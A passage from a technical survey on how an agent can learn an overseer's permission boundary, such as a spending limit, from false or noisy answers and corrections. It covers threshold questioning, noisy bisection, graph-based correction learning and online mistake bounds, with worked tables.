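Each discarded group contains at most three answers and at least one lie. There are at most *rQ* lies, so the agent discards at most 3*rQ* answers and keeps at least (1 − 3*r*)*Q*. Each halving uses up to two of the kept answers, so the whole search needs at most 2 log *n* of them, plus one at the end. The agent therefore needs at most (2 log *n* + 1)/(1 − 3*r*) questions, rounded up. If the final level were wrong, every confirmation of it would be a further lie, and the overseer would have exceeded the budget. The critical fraction here is one third because one lie can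 spoil three answers, so at that rate the agent could have to discard every answer.

Threshold questions make it harder to track which answers support a block, because each answer limits the boundary on only one side. The agent therefore needs two answers to trust a block, one for each end. In a simple version of the strategy, it asks about the midpoint of the block. If the answer points to the left half, for example, it then asks again about the left end. If the second answer is consistent, the agent has a new, smaller block with an answer for each end. If it is inconsistent, the agent discards both new answers and the two that supported the old block. Because a single lie can make the agent discard four answers, this version works only for *r* below a quarter, where it takes 2(log *n* + 1)/(1 − 4*r*) questions.

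To reach one third, the agent confirms both ends of each block *s* times before halving it again, where *s* is 2/(1 − 3*r*) rounded up. Most contradictions then spoil only three answers, and at most about one in every *s* spoils four, so the average loss per lie is at most 3 + 1/*s* answers. The extra confirmations raise the bound to 8 log *n*/(1 − 3*r*)². At *r* = 0.3, the agent must confirm both ends of every block 20 times.

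The following table gives the number of questions that each method guarantees to be enough for 1,024 levels.

| Method | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree questions, trusted and discarded answers | 30 | 210 |
| Threshold questions, simple version | 37 | no guarantee |
| Threshold questions, repeated confirmation | 164 | 8,000 |
| Threshold questions, weights of Dereniowski and colleagues | 57 | 2,773 |
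| Threshold questions, Berlekamp's weights with *k* = *rQ* | 15 | under 700 |

Dereniowski and colleagues get their figures from a search that gives each level a weight and divides the weight by a constant whenever an answer contradicts that level. When *r* = (1 − ε)/3, the search needs at most 4 ln *n*/ε² threshold questions.

The last row applies the 1980 guarantee of Rivest and colleagues to a proportional budget. An agent that plans 15 questions at *r* = 0.1 faces at most one lie, and 15 threshold questions are enough to handle one lie. This older guarantee also leads to a limit of one third. It requires *k* questions beyond the counting bound, and the counting bound requires *k* to be less than half of the remaining *Q* − *k* questions, which is equivalent to *k* < *Q*/3. For a scale of ordinary size, the formula 8 log *n*/(1 − 3*r*)² therefore greatly overstates the difficulty. The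 advantage of the strategy of trusted and discarded answers is its simplicity. The agent keeps a short list of answers it can inspect, and each time it discards some, it knows that at least one of them was a lie.

All the methods slow down sharply as the fraction of false answers, *r*, approaches one third. Going from *r* = 0.1 to *r* = 0.3 multiplies the tree-question bound by 7 and the repeated-confirmation bound by nearly 50. In theory, the boundary can still be found when the overseer is wrong 30 per cent of the time, but this may take several hundred questions, and few people would answer that many about a spending limit.

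Some types of question can't locate a boundary among many levels even when only a modest fraction of answers are false. Dhagat and colleagues show that an agent that may ask only about the boundary's binary digits can distinguish at most 2 to the power (*Q* − *k*)/(*k* + 1) levels, where *Q* is the number of questions, *r* is the fraction of answers that may be false, *k* is *rQ*, and both *k* and the exponent are rounded down. At *r* = 0.1 the exponent never exceeds 9, however large *Q* is, so the agent can find a boundary among 512 levels but not among 1,024. Answers about one digit provide no check on the others, so the liar can concentrate its false answers on whichever digit has the least support.

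### Threshold questions fixed in advance

Batch questioning with threshold questions is much weaker still. A scale of *n* levels has *n* − 1 useful threshold questions, one for each gap between neighbouring levels. Only one of them separates any given pair of neighbours. The others have the same true answer for both levels, so asking them more often doesn't help tell the two apart.

Write *k* for *rQ* rounded down. If the agent asks some threshold question at most 2*k* times, the liar can again split the answers evenly, which keeps the levels on both sides of that gap within the budget. To prevent this, the agent has to ask all *n* − 1 questions at least 2*k* + 1 times. That is also enough, since the majority answer to each question is then true. The agent therefore succeeds exactly when

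(*n* − 1)(2*k* + 1) ≤ *Q*

For a long list, *k* is close to *rQ*, and the condition limits *n* to about 1/(2*r*) + 1, regardless of the number of questions. At *r* = 0.1, the agent can tell apart about six levels. On a scale up to $1,023, it might learn which of six bands, each about $170 wide, contains the limit. At *r* = 0.01, it could distinguish about 51 levels.

Short lists of questions do slightly better because the number of lies allowed is rounded down. At *r* = 0.1, nine questions allow no lies and separate ten levels, while 19 questions allow one lie and separate only seven.

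A batch of random questions could separate all 1,024 levels at the same rate of lying, so the difficulty comes from asking threshold questions in a batch. An adaptive agent can succeed with threshold questions because, once the overseer has committed to its earlier answers, the agent only has to guard against lies at the few gaps between levels that still matter.

If some answers may be malicious, a fixed list of "is this much too far?" questions can establish only a coarse boundary, and adding more questions won't make it more precise. I think this is the most practical result in the section for anyone designing a questionnaire about limits.

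### Threshold questions under a prefix-bounded budget

With a prefix-bounded budget, the agent can go back to ordinary bisection and repeat each question until one answer has come up too many times for every instance of it to be a lie. Aslam and Dhagat analyse this method for every *r* below one half. But each repetition also increases the number of lies the overseer may tell.

Suppose the overseer could still tell *L* more lies when the agent starts on a new question. If the agent hears the same answer *a* times, those answers could all be false as long as *a* is no more than *L* + *ra*, so the agent needs about *L*/(1 − *r*) of them to be sure. By then the allowance has grown to about *L*/(1 − *r*), and an overseer who has told the truth so far carries all of it into the next question. Over log *n* questions, the allowance grows by a factor of (1/(1 − *r*)) to the power log *n*, which equals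 *n* to the power log(1/(1 − *r*)).

That exponent is below 1 for every *r* below one half, so the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of levels. At *r* = 0.4 the exponent is about 0.74. The best earlier bound for rates between a third and a half had an exponent of log(1/(1 − 2*r*)), which is about 2.3 at *r* = 0.4 and requires far more questions than asking about every level in turn.

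For 1,024 levels, the method works well at low rates of false answers. At *r* = 0.1, the first nine answers must be true, which leaves two levels, and at most three more questions decide between them. The total of twelve is only two more than with a perfectly truthful overseer. At *r* = 0.3, if the overseer answers truthfully through the first nine halvings, the agent needs 38 questions to complete them. The overseer can then use the lies it has not yet told to prolong the last halving for another 55 questions, for a total of 93. At *r* = 0.4, the same tactic takes 507 questions, 405 of them on the final choice between two neighbouring levels.

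Borgstrom and Kosaraju (1993), in *Comparison-based search in the presence of errors*, reduced the growth in the number of threshold questions to order log *n*. They had to handle the case where one level holds most of the weight. No threshold question can then split the weight evenly, because the heavy level falls entirely on one side, and an answer that favours that level removes very little weight.

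Dereniowski and colleagues adapt the technique and describe how it deals with this. After each answer, the agent adds to the tallies of the levels that the answer contradicts, as usual. It also assigns one *virtual lie* to the level next to the threshold on the side the answer indicates. This reduces the weight of a leading candidate even when the answers support it, so the agent can keep making progress on the others. Each question produces one virtual lie, so only a few levels can receive a large share of them. The agent sets those levels aside without rejecting them.

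With *r* = (1 − ε)/2, the agent sets aside at most 4/ε levels (20 at *r* = 0.4), and after order log *n*/ε² questions at most one other candidate remains. It then bisects this short list with repeated questions. The compounding that slowed the simpler method now occurs over only a few halvings, and their number doesn't depend on *n*. The full search takes order log *n*/ε⁴ questions. This is a great improvement for a very long scale, but halving the distance between *r* and one half multiplies the bound by 16.

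## How much easier are random errors than malicious ones?

A liar who may falsify a third of the answers can choose which ones so that the agent never finds the boundary. If errors are instead random, and each answer is independently wrong with probability *p* below one half, the agent can find the boundary using only threshold questions, though never with certainty.

### Weighing the levels

The method is *noisy bisection*. The agent starts by giving every level the same weight and asks about the level that comes closest to splitting the total weight in half. After the answer, it multiplies the weight of each level that fits the answer by 1 − *p* and the weight of each level that contradicts it by *p*. It then repeats the process with the new weights.

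This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. If all levels were equally likely at first, a level's share of the total weight is the probability that it is the boundary, given the answers so far, so the agent can stop once one level has, say, 99 per cent of the weight.

In this example, there are eight possible limits, from $0 to $700 in steps of $100, and the overseer errs with probability 0.1. The true limit is $200, but the overseer's first answer is false. The table shows the percentage of the weight on each possible limit.

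| Question | Amount asked about | Answer | $0 to $300, each | $400 | $500 | $600 and $700, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | $400 | allowed (false) | 2.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 2 | $600 | too far | 4.2 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | $500 | too far | 7.0 | 63.3 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | $400 | too far | 19.5 | 19.5 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

After the first answer, each level from $400 up has a weight of 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.1125, and each level below has 0.0125. The weights add up to 0.5, so dividing by 0.5 gives shares of 22.5 and 2.5 per cent. The agent next asks about $600 because 55 per cent of the weight now lies below it, the closest it can get to half.

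Plain bisection would have stopped after the third answer and returned $400. Noisy bisection gives $400 a share of only 63 per cent at that point, so it queries the overseer about $400 again. The two answers about $400 cancel out, and every level from $0 to $400 now contradicts exactly one answer. If the overseer makes no more mistakes, the share of $200 passes 99 per cent after the tenth question.

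### How much each answer is worth

When a question splits the weight evenly, the total weight halves whatever the answer is, because one half shrinks by a factor of 1 − *p* and the other by a factor of *p*. The boundary's share is therefore multiplied by 2(1 − *p*) after a true answer and by 2*p* after a false one. At *p* = 0.1, these factors are 1.8 and 0.2. In logarithms, a true answer adds 0.85 and a false one takes away 2.32, for an average gain of 0.53 per question. In general, the average gain is

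(1 − *p*)(1 + log(1 − *p*)) + *p*(1 + log *p*) = 1 − H(*p*)

where H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) is the binary entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain it is whether an answer is true. The boundary starts with a share of 1/*n* and has to reach a share close to 1, so its logarithm must rise by about log *n*. The search therefore takes about

log *n* / (1 − H(*p*))

questions. For 1,024 levels, that is about 19 at *p* = 0.1, 84 at *p* = 0.3 and 1,380 at *p* = 0.45. Close to one half, halving the remaining distance roughly quadruples the number of questions.

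The quantity 1 − H(*p*) is also the capacity of a communication line that flips each bit with probability *p*, which is the highest rate at which the line can carry information reliably. The overseer's answers act as such a line, and the message is log *n* bits long, so no method can do much better. Burnashev and Zigangirov analysed a search of this kind in 1974. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023) describes their method as a special case of a coding scheme by Horstein.

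The full cost includes a charge for reliability. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2025), in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, prove that if all levels are equally likely, the agent can find the right one with probability at least 1 − δ after an average of at most

(log *n* + log(1/δ) + 3) / (1 − H(*p*))

questions. For 1,024 levels and 99 per cent reliability, this gives 37 questions at *p* = 0.1. Extra reliability is cheap, since halving the chance of failure adds only about two questions at *p* = 0.1 and about eight at *p* = 0.3. Plain bisection with majority votes would have to ask each of its ten questions up to nine times to be as reliable. Even if the agent ended each vote as soon as five answers agreed, it would ask about 56 questions on average.

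Burnashev and Zigangirov's own 1974 bound, stated in full in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023), has log((1 − *p*)/*p*) where the newer bound has 3. Dereniowski and colleagues object that this term grows without limit as *p* approaches 0, where the problem should become ordinary bisection. That objection is fair for very reliable overseers, but once *p* exceeds one ninth, the term falls below 3 and the 1974 bound is better. At *p* = 0.3, it gives 151 questions instead of 165.

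Both bounds assume that the boundary's position is random. If an adversary chooses the position but can't control the errors, the leading term stays the same and only the reliability term grows, by a constant factor. An agent that must fix the number of questions beforehand also needs on the order of √(log *n* × log(1/δ)) / (1 − H(*p*)) extra questions, in case the overseer makes more errors than average.

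### A gap in an earlier proof

The derivation above assumes that every question splits the weight evenly, which is rarely possible, especially once a single level holds most of the weight. Dereniowski and colleagues handle this by choosing at random between the two thresholds on either side of the middle, with probabilities that make the split even on average. They also measure progress by the total weight of all levels except the boundary. This total keeps falling even when the boundary holds much of the weight.

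Ben-Or and Hassidim had published almost the same bound in 2008, but Dereniowski and colleagues found two gaps in the proof. Ben-Or and Hassidim sort all the questions by position along the scale and treat the answers within a stretch of the scale as independent coin tosses. The errors are independent, but the agent uses earlier answers to decide where to ask next, so the positions depend on those answers. For example, the answer to the question furthest to the right must be "too far", since "allowed" would have led the agent to ask another question further right.

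Ben-Or and Hassidim also divide the information the agent needs by the average information per answer and take the result as the average number of questions. This step needs a justification because the answers determine when the search stops. Dereniowski and colleagues give one for a related search on networks in an earlier version of their paper. They add up the logarithmic gains and apply Wald's identity, a theorem that the expected total at such a stopping time equals the average gain per step times the expected number of steps. This fix does not change the leading term, log *n*/(1 − H(*p*)).

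### A rate is a weaker promise than a limit

The next table sets random errors beside a liar with a total budget, for 1,024 levels and threshold questions.

| Share of false answers | Random errors, average for 99 per cent reliability | Liar, enough for certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 37 | 15 |
| 30 per cent | 165 | under 700 |
| 45 per cent | 2,720 | impossible |

At error rates of 30 and 45 per cent, random errors are far easier to handle than malicious ones. Random errors are no more likely to affect the answers that distinguish two levels than any other answers, so the correct answers among those that distinguish the levels eventually outnumber the wrong ones.

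In the first row, random errors are harder to handle than malicious ones. With a budget of one tenth, the agent knows that at most one of its 15 answers is false. An overseer who errs at random with probability 0.1 gives two or more false answers out of 15 about 45 per cent of the time. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, prove a lower bound which implies that any method with 99 per cent reliability needs at least about 17 questions on average at this random error rate. When false answers are rare, a firm limit on their number more than makes up for a liar's freedom to choose which answers are false.

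An agent can turn an error rate into a limit on the number of errors by setting the limit above the expected number. The weighted search for at most ten lies needs 51 threshold questions, and an overseer with *p* = 0.1 makes more than ten errors in 51 answers only about 1.1 per cent of the time. This search takes 14 more questions than noisy bisection does on average, but its result doesn't depend on how the errors are spread, as long as there are no more than ten.

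The average number of questions can also be misleading. Gretta and Price describe an algorithm that sometimes gives a wrong answer without asking any questions. An agent allowed to fail with probability δ can do this almost that often, which reduces its average number of questions by almost a fraction δ. Gretta and Price also prove that, for a long scale, any search with a failure probability of δ must ask nearly log *n*/(1 − H(*p*)) questions almost every time it succeeds.

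### Guessing the error rate

Noisy bisection multiplies weights by *p* and 1 − *p*, so the agent has to know *p* or assume a value. Overestimating *p* does limited damage. If the agent assumes 0.3 when the true rate is 0.1, and its questions split the weight evenly, the average gain falls from 0.53 to 0.36 bits per question, and the leading term in the number of questions rises from 19 to about 28.

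Underestimating the error rate is much worse. An agent that assumes a rate of 0.1 subtracts 2.32 from a level for each answer that contradicts it. If the true rate exceeds about 0.27, false answers take more from the correct level than true answers add, and its share tends to shrink. The agent may become confident of a wrong level, and asking more questions doesn't reliably correct it.

*Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) warns that the standard method may fail completely when the error rate is unknown, and calls it unrealistic to assume that a searcher knows the rate at each point. It proposes repeating each question in batches so that the agent can estimate the error rate and the boundary together. In *Probabilistic Bisection Converges Almost as Quickly as Stochastic Approximation* (2016), the agent instead repeats a question until one answer leads by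 a margin that a statistical test sets in advance, then treats the result as a single answer of known reliability. The test eventually ends unless the agent asks exactly at the boundary, where the overseer might answer "allowed" and "too far" equally often.

### Overseers who hesitate near the boundary

A constant error rate doesn't describe most people well. Someone with a limit of about $300 will reject $1,000 without hesitation but may give different answers about $310 on different days. Gretta and Price model this by letting the probability of a "too far" answer rise in any pattern as the level increases. They compare it with finding the dose that kills half of a population, where tests near that dose are the least informative.

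The agent may then be unable to find the exact boundary with a reasonable number of questions, so it looks for a point on the scale where the probability of "too far" is within ε of a target τ. To leading order, searching 1,024 levels with τ at one half takes about 344 questions when ε = 0.1 and 1,380, as before, when ε = 0.05. For small ε, the number of questions is proportional to τ(1 − τ)/ε². A cautious target, such as the level that the overseer rejects only one time in five, therefore takes about a third fewer questions to find than the midpoint at the same ε.

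The search starts with the same updates as before, using *p* = ½ − ε. But when the scale has a wide band of acceptable levels, the agent may keep moving around the band without giving any single level most of the weight. Gretta and Price prove that it then asks a fixed fraction of its questions about acceptable levels. The agent can sort the levels it has asked about, pick a few at regular intervals, and run a simpler search on those.

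In their experiments with ε = 0.1, this method needed fewer questions than bisection with repetition on scales of 1,000 levels or more, and fewer by a factor of 2.3 on a scale of a billion. Karp and Kleinberg, who introduced the model in 2007, gave two algorithms for which the number of questions grows more slowly than it does with repetition. But their constant factors are so large that the better one needs fewer questions than repetition only when the number of levels has more than a hundred billion digits.

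Castro and Nowak, in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, show how much hesitation slows the search for a boundary on a continuous scale. They measure the extra probability of misjudging a randomly chosen point when the boundary is estimated rather than known. If the error rate stays a fixed distance below one half everywhere, this probability falls exponentially with the number of questions *Q*. If the error rate rises steadily to one half at the boundary, the probability falls only in proportion to 1/*Q*. In the second case, halving the distance between the estimate and the true boundary takes about four times as many questions, whereas under constant noise with *p* = 0.1 it takes about two additional questions.

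Adaptive questioning still has an advantage, because questions fixed in advance achieve at best a rate of *Q* to the power −2/3, which means about eight times as many questions for each halving. This advantage shrinks as the uncertain zone gets flatter, and it almost disappears if the overseer's answers are close to coin tosses over a wide range.

An agent using evenly spaced test levels may have one almost exactly on the boundary, where answers carry no information. Castro and Nowak divide the questions among three slightly shifted sets of levels, since at most one set can be badly placed. The agent also doesn't have to know how quickly the hesitation sets in. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) notes that strategies that adjust to an unknown rate already exist for a single scale.

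The overseer's hesitation slows the search but also makes small mistakes less serious. If the overseer can't decide between $300 and $310, an agent that picks either one is following the overseer's wishes about as closely as anyone could. Small mistakes matter more when the boundary marks a physical danger and the overseer is unsure where that danger begins.

### Errors that come back

Noisy bisection depends heavily on errors in repeated answers being independent, because it repeatedly tests the same few levels once one looks most likely. Suppose that the overseer in the eight-level example wrongly believes that $400 is allowed and is right about every other amount. The agent asks about $400 in its first, fourth and sixth questions and hears "allowed" each time. After seven questions, it gives $400 a share of 99.3 per cent, although the true limit is $200, because it has counted one mistake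 as three independent pieces of evidence.

An agent that suspects persistent errors should count each distinct question only once to avoid false confidence, but this limits what it can learn. Only one threshold question separates two neighbouring levels. If its answer is permanently wrong with probability *p*, no method can guarantee more than a 1 − *p* chance of choosing correctly between them. At *p* = 0.1, even asking every possible question can't guarantee more than a 90 per cent chance of finding the exact boundary.

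Levels further apart are easier to distinguish because more questions separate them. If errors on different questions are independent, the chance that most answers across a gap of *d* levels are wrong falls exponentially with *d*. With *n* levels, a gap of order log *n* is therefore wide enough for high reliability. Geissmann and colleagues use this in a search that places an item in a sorted list to within a constant multiple of log *n* positions. The search takes time of order log *n* and works for any constant error probability *p* below one half. For 1,024 levels, the guaranteed margin of error is at least 14 levels in each direction and may be much wider, depending on *p*.

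A margin of $14 on a spending limit is tolerable, but with branching rules there may be no answer that is almost right. *The Query Complexity of Searching Trees with Permanently Noisy Advice* (2025) studies the search for one point in a branching structure. Even at low enough error rates, the number of queries grows as a power of log *n*, and that power increases with the permitted error rate. If an overseer has a fixed misunderstanding, asking a different overseer who doesn't share it may be more useful than asking the first one another question.

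### Errors that come together

Errors can also depend on one another over time, as when a tired overseer makes several mistakes in a row. Xu limits this dependence with two numbers, *s* and *D*. If a particular opening sequence of correct and false answers would have probability *P* under independence, its actual probability may be at most *D* × *P*^*s*. With *s* = 1 and *D* = 1, the errors are exactly independent. When *s* is below 1, each ordinary answer loosens the limit a little, and after enough of them the limit allows errors that are certain to happen.

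For a reference error rate of 10 per cent, Xu's theorem requires *s* to be at least about 0.924. At that value and with *D* = 1, the allowance permits roughly one certain error per 86 ordinary answers, so ten certain errors in a row are permitted only after about 860 ordinary answers. Raising *D* to 1,000 permits three certain errors at the start. The theorem therefore covers occasional lapses in a long record, but not an overseer who makes many errors early on. Xu leaves open whether a smaller *s* would be enough.

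At every step of Xu's search, the agent asks whether the boundary is above the lower end of the current range, whether it is below the upper end, and which half it is in. If a check fails, the agent backtracks. Once only one level remains, the agent accepts it only after it passes a further series of checks, which is longer for levels that took more steps to reach. If *s* exceeds the threshold by a fixed margin, a bound proportional to the depth of the search replaces the cubic one.

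Restarting the search doesn't give the agent a new guarantee, because the limit applies to the overseer's whole record of errors. If the overseer made fewer errors than the limit allowed before the restart, it can still make the rest afterwards.

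## What changes when the overseer corrects a proposal instead of answering a question?

An agent that asks threshold questions chooses what the overseer judges. If the agent instead proposes a complete rule, the overseer chooses what to address and can accept the rule or point out any one error in it. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe (2017) proved in *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* that, under one condition, this process needs no more rounds than bisection, to leading order, even when some corrections are false.

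### Corrections as steps in a graph

In this model, each candidate rule is a node in a graph. An edge joins two rules if the overseer may offer one as a correction of the other, and the designer gives every edge a length. The graph must place every truthful correction on a shortest path from the proposed rule to the right one. The overseer doesn't have to know that the graph exists, and may pick the least helpful correction if several truthful ones are available.

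The agent proposes a *median*, which is a rule with the smallest total distance to all the remaining candidate rules. Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Kempe and Singhal (2017), in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs*, prove that any truthful correction of a median rules out at least half of the candidates. Suppose the agent proposes *q* and the overseer replies with *v*, which is joined to *q* by an edge of length *w*. Every candidate that fits this reply is closer to *v* than to *q* by exactly *w*, because *v* lies on a shortest path from *q* to that candidate. Every other candidate is at most *w* further from *v* than from *q*, because a path from *v* can go through *q*. If more than half of the candidates fitted the reply, *v* would have a smaller total distance than *q*, so *q* would not be a median.

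The agent therefore needs at most log *N* corrections for *N* candidate rules. For the spending limit, the graph is a line of 1,024 levels and the median is the middle level. The overseer corrects each proposal with "lower" or "higher", so the procedure is ordinary bisection.

An agent that proposes medians can need far fewer corrections than one that only makes the change the overseer points out. Suppose the agent has to rank ten kinds of action by risk, and the overseer can only point to two neighbours in the proposed ranking that are in the wrong order. An agent that only swaps those two may need 45 corrections. An agent that proposes medians needs at most 21, because there are 3,628,800 possible rankings and each correction rules out at least half of those that remain. However, each new proposal may look very different from the last.

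### False corrections

Suppose each correction is false with probability *p* < 1/2, independently of the others. A false correction can be anything, including something chosen to mislead. (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe write *p* for the probability of a truthful correction, but the bound is the same.) As in noisy bisection, the agent multiplies each rule's weight by 1 − *p* if the rule agrees with the correction and by *p* if it doesn't, then proposes the weighted median.

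At most half of the weight fits any correction of a weighted median, so the total weight at least halves each time, as it did when a question split the weight evenly. The search therefore takes about

log *N* / (1 − H(*p*))

proposals, the same leading term as for noisy bisection. An overseer who picks its falsehoods carefully gains nothing against this bound, because even the best-chosen one multiplies the right rule's weight by *p* and no less.

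The halving argument doesn't cover the case where one rule holds more than half of the weight, because the overseer's acceptance of that rule is consistent with most of the weight. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe show that the total still halves on average if that heavy rule is wrong. Their agent lists every rule that ever reaches half of the weight and searches again within that list. It then proposes each remaining rule many times and keeps one that the overseer accepts at least half the time. This last step works only if the overseer's errors don't repeat every time the same rule is proposed.

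### Sixteen yes-no rules

Many boundaries are collections of separate rules. Suppose there are 16 kinds of purchase, and the user either permits or forbids each one. That makes 65,536 possible policies, which form the corners of a 16-dimensional cube. Two policies are neighbours if they differ on only one kind of purchase. A correction names one kind that the agent has misclassified.

If every policy is possible, the agent may need 16 corrections, so it gains nothing over asking about each kind in turn. Prior knowledge can reduce that number. Suppose the agent knows that the user forbids exactly one of the 16 kinds. The distance between two policies is the number of kinds on which they disagree, so the median policy treats each kind as most candidates do. Fifteen of the 16 candidates permit any given kind, so the agent proposes to permit everything. The only truthful correction names the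 forbidden kind, which identifies the user's policy.

The agent knows that the proposal "permit everything" is wrong before making it. An agent that could propose only policies that might be right would do much worse. It might propose to forbid only gifts, learn that gifts are fine, and eliminate just one of 16 candidates. In the worst case, it would need 15 corrections. Proposing a policy the agent knows is wrong is useful if the overseer reviews it before the agent acts on it, but reckless otherwise.

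The table adds false corrections, with *p* = 0.1. The user forbids only alcohol, but the first correction is false. The last three columns show the percentage of weight on each policy.

| Proposal | Overseer's reply | Only alcohol forbidden | Only gifts forbidden | Each of the other 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit everything | gifts are forbidden (false) | 4.2 | 37.5 | 4.2 |
| Permit everything | alcohol is forbidden | 28.1 | 28.1 | 3.1 |
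| Permit everything | alcohol is forbidden | 77.9 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| Forbid only alcohol | accepted | 96.9 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Forbid only alcohol | accepted | 99.7 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |

The agent doesn't adopt the false correction about gifts, because candidates with 62.5 per cent of the weight still permit them. Five replies are fewer than the 7.5 that the formula gives for 16 candidates, since a correction that picks out one kind of purchase can carry more than one bit. The agent can't rely on corrections being this informative. For rankings of *n* items, Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe prove that an unhelpful but truthful overseer can force order *n* log *n* corrections, even though a single correction could in principle carry nearly log *n* bits.

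### Where the model fails

The halving proof requires edges that run both ways, or nearly so. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues give the example of a one-way ring of *N* rules, where each rule can be corrected only to the next one. A truthful correction then reveals only that the proposal was wrong, so the agent may need *N* − 1 proposals.

Some natural kinds of correction have no suitable graph. The overseer might, for example, be allowed to name any two items in a ranking that are in the wrong order, however far apart they are. Suppose the right order of four items is ABCD, BCDA, CDAB or DABC. If the agent proposes ABCD, the overseer can reply that D belongs before A, which fits the other three orders. If it proposes CDAB, the overseer can reply that B belongs before C, which also fits the other three. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe show that every proposal has a reply of this sort, and that with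 *n* items it rules out only one of *n* such orders. In a suitable graph, a median proposal would have ruled out half. Swapping two distant items rules out so little because it implies nothing about the items in between. If the overseer instead moves one item ahead of a whole block, and means that it belongs ahead of everything in the block, a suitable graph does exist. An algorithm outside the framework can handle arbitrary swaps with on the order of *n* log *n* corrections, but only if all of them are true.

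Repeating a proposal is less useful than repeating a question. A wrong proposal can have many truthful corrections, and an honest overseer may give a different one each time, so there may be no majority to follow.

Finding the median can also take too much computation, since 20 items have more than 10^18 possible orders. When all corrections are true, the agent can efficiently estimate a median by sampling orders that fit them. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe prove, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that when corrections can be false, no efficient sampler works at every error rate. Their proof uses an error rate so small that a false correction would almost never occur, and they leave open whether an efficient sampler exists for ordinary error rates.

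The most doubtful assumption for safety is that an overseer is equally likely to err whatever the agent proposes. Accepting a complete rule means vouching for every case it covers, including cases the overseer never looked at. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe acknowledge that a user may overlook a misplaced item far down a ranking. An agent that assumes an error rate of 10 per cent treats each acceptance as evidence of 9 to 1 against every rival rule. If the overseer misses a wrong case 40 per cent of the time, and makes no other errors, each acceptance is evidence of only 2.5 to 1. Two acceptances then give about 6 to 1, but the agent counts them as 81 to 1.

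The right rule may also change while the agent is learning. Gao, Maranzatto and Reyzin (2022), in *A Unified Analysis of Dynamic Interactive Learning*, study a rule that moves at most *B* times in *R* rounds, each time to one of at most Δ alternatives. The average number of wrong proposals is at most

(log *N* + *B* log Δ + *R* H(*B*/*R*)) / (1 − H(*p*))

and in the worst case no method can do better to leading order. With 1,024 levels and *p* = 0.1, the bound is about 19 for a fixed limit. If the limit may shift twice in 100 rounds, by one level each time, it rises to 49. Most of the increase comes from not knowing when the shifts happen.

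### Learners that hear only about their mistakes

Often an agent decides cases as they come up, rather than submitting a rule for review, and learns afterwards whether each decision was right. It can't choose the cases. The *halving algorithm* follows the majority of the candidate rules that have never been wrong. Whenever the agent makes a mistake, at least half of those rules were wrong too, so it makes at most log *N* mistakes over any number of cases. This is the majority vote from the purchasing example, applied to one case at a time.

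A single false report would make the halving algorithm discard the right rule for good. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1996), in *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies*, extend it to a best rule that disagrees with the reports up to *k* times, which covers a correct rule and up to *k* false reports. They replace each rule with a set of copies, one for every way of placing at most *k* false reports. One copy of the right rule then agrees with everything the agent hears, and the agent can run the halving algorithm on the copies. It updates only when the overseer reports a mistake, so the number of cases doesn't matter. The number of reported mistakes is at most the largest *q* for which

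2^*q* ≤ *N* × [C(*q*, 0) + C(*q*, 1) + … + C(*q*, *k*)]

This is the counting bound for questions with the inequality reversed. For 1,024 rules, it allows 13 reported mistakes if one report may be false and 20 if three may be, each one fewer than the number of questions in the counting bound. The agent doesn't have to store the copies, because the number left for each rule is Berlekamp's weight from the game of chips. Here the adversary, rather than the questioner, picks the split by choosing the case, but the majority vote ensures that every reported mistake still removes at least half of the weight. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use the link to Ulam's game to prove that when there are enough rules, no deterministic method can improve on this guarantee by more than one mistake.

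The guarantee covers only reported mistakes. If the overseer falsely confirms a decision that crossed the boundary, that mistake goes uncounted, so the actual number of mistakes can exceed the reported number by up to *k*.

When *k* is large, each false report costs a deterministic agent about two reported mistakes. Consider two rules that disagree on every case. An adversary can declare every decision wrong for 2*k* + 1 rounds. Each round counts against only one of the two rules, so at the end one of them still has at most *k* disagreements. An agent that tosses a suitably weighted coin does better, provided the adversary can't foresee the toss. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, work out the best possible average for two rules:

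*k* + (*k* + ½) × C(2*k*, *k*) / 4^*k*

With ten false reports, this is about 11.9 mistakes, compared with 21 for the deterministic agent. Even an agent that knew the right rule could be told ten times that it was wrong, so ten of these mistakes are unavoidable and the false reports add fewer than two more.

Filmus and colleagues prove a similar result for any class of rules, including infinite classes. They use the *Littlestone dimension* *d*, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on a deterministic learner when every report is true. The lowest achievable average number of mistakes is *k* plus a term of order √(*kd*) + *d*. The best guarantee for a deterministic learner is close to 2*k* when *k* is much larger than *d*.

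### Correcting a robot by hand

Robots learn from more literal corrections, in which someone takes over the controls or pushes the arm. The usual method, behaviour cloning, treats the corrected action as the exact target, so the robot copies any error in it. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) interprets corrections more loosely, in a way that resembles the graph model. The robot takes a correction to mean only that a right action lies somewhere in a region, such as a cone that opens from near the robot's own action towards the corrected one. Later corrections add more regions, and the robot learns to act where they overlap.

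Their convergence proof assumes that every region contains at least one right action, which is an error budget of zero. In practice the regions have soft edges, and the designer can widen them if the overseer is imprecise. Li and colleagues tested this with a scripted teacher on four simulated tasks. The table shows average success rates, beside those of a diffusion policy, a strong method that copies the corrected action. (The averages come from the individual task results, which don't quite match two of the averages that Li and colleagues print.)

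| Corrections | Cone-shaped regions | Ball-shaped regions | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
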